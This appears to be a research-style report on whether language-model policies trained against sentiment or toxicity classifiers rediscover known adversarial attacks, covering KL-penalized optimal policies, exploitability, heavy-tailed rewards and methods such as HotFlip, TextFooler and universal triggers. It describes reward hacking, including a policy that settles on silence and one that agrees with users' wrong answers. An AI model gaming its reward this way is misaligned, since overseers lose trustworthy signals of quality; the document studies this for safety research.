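# Do policies optimized against text classifiers rediscover known adversarial attacks?

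## The question and the concepts it needs

A text classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Security researchers attack these classifiers by searching for misspellings, synonym swaps or odd phrases that produce a wrong label. Other researchers use a classifier's output as a reward and train a language model by reinforcement learning to write text that scores well. Both procedures search for high-scoring text, so they might find the same attacks.

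In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put the words "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.6% to 23.6%. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) trained the language model GPT-2 to finish half-written film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the reward. Would a model like theirs write "comedy comedy blutarsky" after enough training? If so, developers could use an attack that takes little compute to find out which classifiers make bad rewards before training a model against them, and a classifier that resists attack might also make a safer reward.

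### From classifier to reward

A sentiment classifier outputs the probability *p* that a text is positive. The model computes the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), then converts them to *p* with a fixed function. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 4.6 to 99%, and 8 to 99.97%.

Either number can serve as the reward, but probability flattens out near the top. Going from 99% to 99.97% adds less than 0.01 in probability and more than 3 in log-odds. Log-odds have no ceiling, so a reward based on them keeps growing long after any reader would agree that the text is positive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used log-odds from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews.

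Reward models (which are trained to predict human preferences), translation metrics and language models acting as judges also fill this role. Like classifiers, they turn a text into a number, and this report calls them all "scorers". The "policy" is the language model being trained against a scorer, and the "starting model" is the same model before this training.

In each step of policy training, the policy samples a continuation of a prompt, the scorer scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make continuations with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. In their sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used book passages of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) as prompts, and the policy added 24 tokens to each. They trained on 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, or roughly two thousand rounds.

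The training algorithm uses only the score. Wallace and colleagues' search had more information because it used the classifier's gradients, which indicate how swapping one word for another would change the output. Policy training also can't reinforce a phrase until the policy happens to produce it. A run can't jump directly to a string that the starting model almost never writes, but it may get there through intermediate phrases that each score a little better than the last.

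Most training setups add a cost for drifting away from the starting model, the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the raw score *r* with

$$r - \beta\,\bigl[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \rho(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation, π the policy's probability for that continuation and ρ the starting model's. The bracket equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which researchers measure in units called nats. The weight β sets the price. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has made some continuation a thousand times likelier than it was. The log ratio is then 6.9 and the penalty 0.69. If that continuation moves the classifier from 99% to 99.97%, the gain of 3.4 in log-odds easily covers the cost.

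The penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the scorer's output is meaningful. It also supplies part of the task, since a sentiment classifier does not measure whether a story is coherent or stays on topic. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, their policy produced gibberish with a score equivalent to 99.97% positive. The penalty is largest for strings that the starting model would hardly ever write, such as "comedy comedy blutarsky".

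### Attacks, exploits and scores that the text deserves

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. An image can be altered invisibly, but text has no invisible edits of that kind, so the definition has to state which edits are allowed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, start with a text that the classifier labels correctly and look for an edited version that changes the label while meeting a set of constraints. Depending on the purpose, the edit must preserve the meaning, keep the grammar intact, change few characters, or look natural to a reader. In their opening example, changing "film" to "films" in the review line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped the classifier's prediction.

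The constraints matter because without them an attacker could raise a bad review's score by rewriting it as a good review, and the classifier would have made no mistake. Real attacks also tend to change the meaning. TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call an error. After Morris and colleagues tightened the checks on meaning and grammar, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem and excluded sentiment words from their search to avoid triggers such as "amazing".

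A policy has no original label to preserve. It receives half a review and can finish it in any way, so the obvious way to get a high score is to write something positive. In *Taken out of context*, a 2023 study that used a film-review classifier as part of a reward, the line "Candyman is an amazing movie that is both thrilling and engaging" scored 0.978. This is acceptable behavior, even though the line contains a word that Wallace and colleagues had to ban from their attack, because a well-behaved policy ought to use that word.

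High reward alone therefore doesn't show that a policy has found an exploit. An exploit is a kind of output that raises the score without a matching gain in the quality the scorer was meant to measure. To detect one, an experimenter needs a separate measure of that quality, called a "gold score". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic answer-checkers, uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has higher expected reward but lower expected true value than the other. The paper adds that the condition for hacking depends on the current policy, so it can hold at some points in a run and not at others. Finding no exploits at an early checkpoint is therefore only weak evidence that a later one has none.

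The gold score is easy to get for programming tasks. In one of the two test environments of *SimHack* (2026), a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example printed in the prompt and none of the held-out tests. Film reviews have no held-out tests, so the gold score has to come from human readers or a stronger model, and many sentiment experiments have neither. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sentiment classifier as the ground truth in its film-review task. This is a reasonable way to compare training algorithms, but it can't reveal exploits of the classifier because the score and the gold score are the same number.

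Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to attack classifiers deliberately. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a model to alter film reviews and news items so that classifiers would mislabel them. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a similar attack using a paraphrasing model. In both cases, the researchers designed the reward to produce errors. Whether a policy finds an attack that nobody asked for is a separate question.

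### Three things "rediscover" can mean

In the literal sense, a policy rediscovers an attack when it writes the same string. Checking this is mostly a text search through the policy's outputs. The attack and the training run should use the same classifier, or at least two classifiers that the string misleads equally. The search should also cover the starting model's outputs, since a model finishing film reviews will sometimes write "comedy" even before this training.

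On a looser reading, a policy rediscovers an attack if it uses the same kind of manipulation, even if it never produces a string that an attack had found. It might misspell words, repeat phrases many times or insert irrelevant ones, all of which are familiar from the attack literature. To establish this, someone has to sort the outputs by technique and then show that the technique raises the classifier's score. If deleting a repeated phrase lowers the score while human readers judge the sentiment as before, the repetition was responsible for the higher score.

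The two searches may also produce text with no surface features in common that still exploits the same weakness in the scorer. Wallace and colleagues give an example from another task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one classifier predict contradiction for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. They linked such triggers to known biases in the classifier's training data. A policy rewarded by that classifier for writing contradictions might use fluent, grammatical negation and never open a sentence with a stray "nobody", yet it would be exploiting the same fault.

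Evidence for a shared weakness has to be causal. One test is to paste the phrases the policy uses most into negative reviews and see whether the label flips. Another is to harden the scorer against an attack by retraining it on examples it misclassified, which is also called adversarial training. If this also makes the policy's exploit less effective, the attack and the exploit probably had a common source. When an attack and a policy use the same strings against the same scorer, they normally share a weakness, but they can also share one while using different strings.

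There is some reason to expect few literal matches with known attacks. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier work that reward hacking mostly stays within meaningful text and exploits superficial features correlated with high reward, while some adversarial inputs, such as empty characters and malformed tokens, are hardly language at all. This conclusion is about reward models, and Ziegler and colleagues' gibberish is a clear exception. Some exploits also resemble no known attack string. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a policy playing a teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. It settled on mutual silence because an empty reply counted as neutral and reliably earned a reward of 0.5.

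### Two measurements on one scorer

Whether robustness to attack makes a scorer a safer reward is a separate question from rediscovery, and it takes two numbers for each scorer.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended wrong score. The rate depends on the attack as well as the scorer, as shown by the fall from over 80% to under 20% under stricter constraints. It also depends on the search budget. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, gave most of their attacks up to 512 rounds of editing, and report that smaller budgets can make a scorer look more robust than it is. They also extend the definition to scorers that output no label, such as reward models, where an attack succeeds when a response that people rejected outscores the one they chose.

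Exploitability is how far score and gold score come apart after a stated amount of policy training. With *S* for the average score, *G* for the average gold score, π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained policy,

$$E = [S(\pi) - S(\pi_0)] - [G(\pi) - G(\pi_0)]$$

Suppose a classifier labels 50% of the starting model's continuations positive and 98% of the trained policy's, while human readers label 50% and 75% positive. The classifier score rose 48 points and the human (gold) score rose 25, so exploitability is 23 points. The subtraction only makes sense if both scores are on the same scale, and raw log-odds from two different classifiers usually aren't.

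This follows Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which treats the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the scorer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The gold score, from the large model, rose at first and then fell. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls cases like this reward over-optimization, where the score being optimized keeps improving but actual quality eventually degrades. Exploitability as defined here is broader, since a gap can open while the gold score is still rising.

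"A stated amount of training" is usually measured by KL from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, and they advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods. A fair comparison between scorers would hold the method, the starting model and the prompts fixed.

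Once both numbers are measured for each scorer, we can test whether one predicts the other by checking whether scorers with high attack success rates also tend to have high exploitability. Even three scorers are too few for this test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is an example of the scale required. It benchmarked 17 reward models and used them to train policies, though its benchmarks measured accuracy and not resistance to attack. The correlation might also be weak. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

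Size could mislead in the other direction. Gao and colleagues saw less over-optimization with larger reward models. If larger scorers also resist attack better, the two measurements would be correlated even without a direct link between them. Comparing one scorer before and after hardening avoids much of this problem because its size stays the same.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured both attack success and exploitability on each of a set of sentiment or toxicity classifiers. The closest study, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), is on mathematics. It attacked process reward models, which grade a solution step by step, and also trained policies against such models, but it covered only three models from two families. Tamber and colleagues, and before them *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), report that hardened reward models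 are harder for a policy to exploit. For sentiment and toxicity, the evidence on attacks and the evidence on training have to come from separate studies, which often use different classifiers.

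## What theory predicts

The relation between attacks and exploits follows partly from the training objective. For a given scorer, starting model and penalty weight β, a short formula gives the policy that perfect training would produce and shows which exploits that policy would use.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize the average penalized reward. For a single prompt *x*, that average is

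$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where π is again the policy, ρ the starting model and *r* the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which policy maximizes this quantity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the algebra. The first step is to replace *r* with β ln exp(*r*/β), which is the same number, and to merge the two logarithms:

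$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, *Z*, fixes that and defines a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of this policy, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

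The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each continuation by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. An exploit therefore needs a high reward and also a large enough starting probability for the multiplication to matter. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares two outputs *a* and *b* directly, which makes *Z* cancel:

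$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The same ratio holds for two groups of outputs if all members of a group earn the same reward. The starting probabilities in each group then simply add up to its "prior mass". Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for β gives the penalty weight at which a rarer, better-rewarded group *a* draws level with a commoner group *b*:

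$$\beta_{\text{level}} = \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\ln\left[\rho(b)/\rho(a)\right]}$$

Below this weight, *a* is the more common of the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective does not depend on the starting model. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring continuation, however unlikely it was under the starting model. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. If one trigger phrase scored highest after every prompt, the best unpenalized policy would write it every time.

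### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves. Suppose half of a starting model's continuations are ordinary positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier gives these a 0.98 probability of being positive. The classifier gives a meaningless three-token trigger a probability of 1.00. The starting model writes each of the three tokens with probability 1 in 100,000, so the trigger's prior mass is 10⁻¹⁵.

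If the reward is the classifier's probability, the trigger gains 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02 over an ordinary positive review. The logarithm of the ratio between the prior masses is ln(0.5/10⁻¹⁵), or about 33.8. The trigger draws level at

$$\beta = \frac{0.02}{33.8} \approx 0.0006$$

If the reward is the log-odds instead, the ordinary reviews earn about 4 and the trigger, whose probability is only 1.00 after rounding, might earn 12. The prior masses haven't changed, so the trigger now draws level at

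$$\beta = \frac{12-4}{33.8} \approx 0.24$$

The best policy switches abruptly to the trigger as β falls. With log-odds, it writes the trigger about once for every 1,300 ordinary positive reviews at β = 0.3, and about 470 times for every one at β = 0.2.

The trigger can be as likely as ordinary reviews without being the most common output, because other exploits compete with it. Suppose the starting model also produces fluent but absurdly extravagant praise, with a prior mass of one in a thousand and log-odds of 8. As β falls, this praise becomes as likely as ordinary reviews at β = 4/6.2, or about 0.64, long before the trigger does. The trigger overtakes the extravagant praise only when β falls to about 0.14. As a developer weakens the penalty, the best policy therefore shifts from ordinary praise to exaggerated praise, and only later to nonsense. The order depends on the numbers, but fluent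 exploits have much more prior mass than nonsense triggers, which fits the observation that reward hacking mostly stays within meaningful text.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, applied the formula to a real language model and a judge whose known flaw was rewarding agreement with the user. The model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Because there were only two possible outputs, the researchers could compute the best policy exactly, without training. The model started out wrong 3.1% of the time. The best policy was wrong 6.4% of the time at a penalty weight of 1, 37.7% at 0.25 and 89.5% at 0.125. The exploit needed no strange text, and because it was already fairly common, a moderate penalty couldn't prevent it.

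### Why the scale of the reward matters

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, but multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by ten. Two studies that both report β = 0.1 may therefore have applied very different amounts of optimization pressure if their rewards are on different scales.

Switching the reward from probability to log-odds stretches both ends of the scale. The step from 0.98 to the trigger's 1.00 covers a fiftieth of the range of probabilities, but in log-odds it is as long as the step from 0.02 to 0.98. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the probability reward still writes only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ triggers per ordinary positive review, while the best policy for the log-odds reward writes about 10²⁰. The classifier is the same in both cases, and so is the success rate of any attack on its labels.

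A reward between 0 and 1 also keeps any continuation's probability from growing by a factor of more than exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A trigger with a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would therefore stay below one output in forty billion, even if it fooled the classifier completely. Log-odds rewards, which Ziegler and colleagues used, have no such limit.

The reward can also be the logarithm of *p*, the classifier's probability that a continuation is positive. Korbak and colleagues show that with this reward and β = 1, the best policy is the starting model conditioned on a positive classification. Sampling from the starting model and keeping each continuation with probability *p* would produce the same distribution. If *p* averages one half over the starting model's continuations, this policy can at most double the frequency of any string. It would still write flawed reviews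 that the classifier scores highly, in roughly the same proportions as the starting model, but it would almost never use a trigger.

### What a policy can find by sampling

The best-policy formula describes where training would end up with unlimited samples and perfect optimization. Real training reinforces only text the policy has generated. If a continuation has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of containing the trigger, the trigger would appear an average of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times in the 2 million continuations from one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs. The classifier's reward for the trigger, however high, would therefore almost certainly never affect training.

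A policy can still find a three-token trigger if parts of it raise the score on their own. Suppose the first token alone raises the score slightly. It appears about 20 times in 2 million continuations, and if the training algorithm picks up this faint signal, the token becomes common. The policy can then learn to add the second token, and then the third. This takes a few stages of perhaps 100,000 samples each, compared with about 10¹⁵ samples to find the whole phrase at once. If the three tokens raise the score only in combination, the policy can't learn them one at a time, because the first token alone brings no reward and the penalty discourages writing it more often.

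This problem is milder for attack algorithms that use gradients. They also improve a trigger word by word, but they can try words that no language model would write in that position. A known trigger is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will find, unless someone also checks whether its partial phrases raise the score.

A policy can get past the sampling limit and drift toward unusual text, because a language model uses the same weights for all its outputs. Reinforcing one phrase also changes the probability of similar phrases that the model has never written. Ziegler and colleagues' policy reached gibberish when it was trained without a penalty.

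In some experiments, the limit probably does more than the penalty to keep policies away from rare strings. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set β to 0.0001 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the relative odds of two outputs by *e*¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the best policy would produce almost nothing but the top-scoring strings. Some of their policies moved more than 200 nats from the starting model, while writing the three-token trigger every time would take only about 35. A policy could therefore never come across the trigger even though the penalty would easily allow it.

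### Worst case and weighted average

Attack success rate and exploitability summarize a scorer's errors in different ways. An attack starts from a given text and succeeds if its search finds any permitted edit that produces the wrong score, however unlikely that edit is. The success rate is therefore the worst case among each text's permitted edits, averaged over the texts.

Exploitability is an average over everything a policy writes. Let *e* be the scorer's error on a continuation, meaning its score minus the gold score. The definition of exploitability then rearranges to the policy's average error minus the starting model's average error. For the best policy, this difference has an exact form:

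$$E = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\rho\!\left(e,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\right]}$$

Here *e* is the constant, about 2.718, and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's continuations of a prompt. Exploitability is high when the continuations with the largest rewards are also the ones the scorer overrates. A scorer can make many errors and still have an exploitability near zero if its errors are unrelated to the size of the reward.

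The two measurements can disagree completely. Imagine a sentiment classifier that classifies opinions perfectly but mistakes a description of a happy scene for a favorable review. It makes this mistake only when the text contains several sentences of cheerful plot summary, so an attack limited to changing a few words of a negative review never succeeds. Suppose the starting model's continuations fall into the following groups, with log-odds as the reward and β = 1.

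| Continuation | Prior mass | Log-odds | Positive to a reader? | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy plot summary | 5% | 8 | No | 86% |
| Positive review | 45% | 4 | Yes | 14% |
| Negative review | 50% | −4 | No | under 0.01% |

The classifier labels 50% of the starting model's output positive and nearly 100% of the best policy's. Readers label 45% of the starting model's output positive, but only 14% of the best policy's. Exploitability is about 81 points, even though the classifier's attack success rate is zero.

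In the reverse case, a classifier is right about everything the starting model is at all likely to write but gives a probability of 1.00 to any text containing the three-token trigger. An attacker allowed to insert three tokens succeeds every time. But with that probability as the reward and β = 0.1, the best policy writes the trigger less than once in forty billion outputs, and exploitability is practically zero.

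Attacks can also move the score in a direction that doesn't help a policy. TextFooler's rewrite of "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" made a positive review look negative to the classifier. This counts toward the attack success rate, but a policy rewarded for positive sentiment would gain nothing from it. An attack benchmark that mixes both directions will therefore predict exploitability less well than one limited to errors that raise the reward.

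These constructions prove only that neither measurement determines the other. In practice, the same training data and shortcuts may cause both kinds of error, in which case the two would be correlated. The correlation should be stronger for attacks that produce fluent text, because the starting model already assigns such text some probability.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A small prior mass does not protect against rare exploits if their rewards are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true value and error, and ask how often the starting model produces extreme errors. A distribution is "heavy-tailed" if the probability of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Otherwise it is "light-tailed", like the normal distribution.

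They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by producing extreme outputs slightly more often. Suppose a reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Those outputs score 1,500 on average, so a policy that raises their share to one in a thousand gains about 1.5 in average reward, at a KL of only 0.013 nats. If the probability were *e*⁻ᵗ instead, which counts as light-tailed here, raising the share of outputs above 1,000 to one in a thousand would gain only about 1, at a KL of about 0.99 nats. Going further out into the heavy tail lowers the KL needed for the same gain. With such a tail, *Z* in the best-policy formula is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy for training to approach.

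In 999 cases out of 1,000 such a policy behaves like the starting model, so its outputs are hardly any better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed.

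Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then ran a gradient-based attack to look for extreme rewards that sampling would miss. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. By the break-even formula, the string would be worth using only at a β below roughly 0.0014. It is far less probable than the invented trigger in the worked example. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might have found a better string.

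Heavy tails can't arise if the reward is a classifier's probability, which can't exceed 1, but they could if the reward is log-odds. A model that reads texts of limited length does have a largest possible output, but that maximum may be too high to matter in practice. Another way to prevent the problem is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The paper proves that this rules out unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of moderately heavy tails.

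Optimizing against a scorer can fail even if its errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under continued optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails. They describe a scorer whose errors are light-tailed and average zero but occur only on outputs of middling quality. The highest scores then go to middling outputs that the scorer happens to overrate, and optimizing harder never leads to excellent ones. A sentiment classifier could easily have such errors, for instance if it were accurate on plain statements of opinion and erratic on vague enthusiasm.

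### The policy as an adversary

There is also a broader reason to expect exploitation, which doesn't depend on a formula. Determined attackers have repeatedly made neural networks fail, including networks that perform superbly on ordinary inputs. These attackers search for inputs that a network mistakenly scores highly. Policy training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can find such inputs without aiming for mistakes. The search doesn't have to be sophisticated, because many successful attack algorithms are much simpler than the networks they defeat. On this view, a policy in training is an adversary of its scorer, whatever its developers intend. Korbak and colleagues make the same connection, warning that reward models have adversarial examples that policies can exploit.

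The best-policy formula supports this argument's claim about incentives. It gives less support to the comparison with attackers, because an attacker can choose any string, while a policy has to find exploits in text it is already somewhat likely to write.

The main reply to the argument is that developers can retrain the scorer during optimization. When a policy finds an exploit, it appears in the policy's outputs, which people label as bad so that the next version of the scorer gives them lower scores. The scorer then only has to be accurate on what the current policy writes, rather than on every possible attack, though a less robust scorer will need more labels. This reply assumes that the exploit doesn't also fool the people labeling the outputs.

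How reassuring this is depends on how many labels the repairs take. A few may be enough if one correction teaches the scorer to reject a whole family of exploits. But if almost every exploit needs its own correction, the number of labels could grow so large that the scorer saves no work, and developers might as well reward the policy with human ratings directly. Experience with adversarial training suggests the second case is more likely, since models usually remain vulnerable to new attacks after practical amounts of it. The labels also arrive after the policy has already received reward for bad behavior, and later training may not fully remove what it learned.

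Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining directly, though on general instructions and with small models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers. In each of four rounds, it labeled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and optimized a policy against it. The gap between the smaller model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero for policies more than about 200 nats from the starting model, but in the fourth round they stayed positive at such distances. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

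The results also support the concern about timing. Retraining worked best when each round started from the original model and used the labels from all previous rounds. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a newer reward model. The experiment was a favorable test of retraining because the stand-in for human labelers defined the gold score and so could not be fooled.

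The number of labels needed depends heavily on which outputs people label. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a scorer that is accurate on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. The scorer looks accurate on a sample from the starting model because the rare outputs hardly ever appear there. In their trivia experiment, with 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the best policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time. Labeling answers from the policy optimized against the flawed scorer reduced the error rate to 4.8%. Their method, which also samples from the optimized policy but favors outputs to which that policy assigns low probability, reduced it to 2.1%.

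Labeling the optimized policy's outputs works less well when a scorer has several flaws of different sizes. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the scorer overrated by different amounts, the optimized policy concentrated on the most overrated one and rarely produced the other three. Retraining on the labels fixed that flaw but left the overall loss almost as large as before. Further rounds could uncover the remaining flaws in turn, so the amount of retraining would grow with the number of flaws. An attack that finds many of them in advance could save some of these rounds, if they are ones a policy would reach.

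## Known attacks on sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers go back to the spam filters of the mid-2000s, but researchers developed most of the standard methods between 2017 and 2021, against small classifiers of film reviews, news items and online comments. Each attack's relevance to policy training depends on how likely a language model is to write the kind of text the attack uses and on whether a reader would disagree with the classifier's score.

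### Character edits and the gradient shortcut

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news items into four topics. In an item about the "mood of optimism" at a South African township's 100th birthday, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier's output from "World" at 57% to "Science/Technology" at 95%. The attack could alter up to 10% of an item's characters but could not turn one known word into another. It succeeded 98% of the time. The changes had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy in sorting the same items fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

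Such small edits work because the classifier builds its representation of a word from the letters, and a single change can move that representation a long way. After "local" became "loral", the words with the closest representations included "moral" and "coral".

Trying every letter in every position would mean running the classifier once for each candidate. HotFlip avoids this with an estimate. Inside the classifier, each token (here a letter, in other attacks a word) corresponds to a list of numbers, the vector **v**. Let *L* be the loss, a number that is small when the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants. The effect of replacing token *i* with another token, whose vector is **v′**, is then roughly

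$$L(\mathbf{v}') - L(\mathbf{v}_i) \approx (\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_i} L$$

The gradient ∇*L* gives the change in the loss when the vector moves a tiny step in any direction, and the formula assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to **v′**. One backward pass through the classifier yields the gradients for all positions, and scoring each candidate then takes only one dot product. For a three-word phrase and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, this replaces 60,000 runs of the classifier. Because the estimate is rough, attacks run the classifier on the most promising candidates and use beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward at once.

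The same method can swap whole words, but this easily changes the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a sentiment classifier for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. They required the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. Under these rules they found only 41 successful attacks, for 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. In one of them, a scathing review said that "enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier. A policy could easily exploit that error by putting strong praise into a text that is negative overall.

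### Synonyms and words from a language model

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the synonym attack that produced the "sappy motorbike". TextFooler needs no gradients. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's output changes. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms, discards any that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure, and tries the rest. It repeats this with the next word until the label flips.

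The attack's main target was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly adapt for classification. On long film reviews from IMDB, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. On short reviews, it reduced accuracy to 11.5%, while swapping the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 68.3%.

In one example, a negative review said the characters were in "contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. The classifier labeled the review positive after "contrived situations" was changed to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Human judges gave the original and altered versions of short reviews the same label 92% of the time. Morris and colleagues reached a much less favorable verdict using stricter checks.

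*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces words with ones that BERT predicts from the rest of the text, so they fit their surroundings better than entries from a list of synonyms. On IMDB reviews, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and it needed fewer than half as many queries as TextFooler. Changing "story" to "plot" in a complaint about a BBC adaptation turned the prediction from negative to positive. However, BERT is poor at telling synonyms from antonyms, and some antonyms got past the attack's filter. Human judges' accuracy fell from 91% on the original reviews to 85% on the altered ones.

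TextFooler and BERT-Attack tailor each word substitution, such as "plot" for "story", to one review and one classifier. Jin and colleagues altered reviews to fool one IMDB classifier, and two other classifiers still labeled 75% to 90% of them correctly. A policy could make the same substitutions, but training reinforces habits that increase reward across many prompts, so a swap that works in a single sentence is of little use to it. Attacks that work on any input are a better guide to what a policy might learn.

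### Phrases that work on any review

To find a universal trigger, Wallace and colleagues start with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews. They average the gradient over the batch, use the formula above to choose better words, and repeat with new batches. The phrase "comedy comedy blutarsky" made negative reviews look positive to the classifier, and "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers were more effective. A single word reduced accuracy to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

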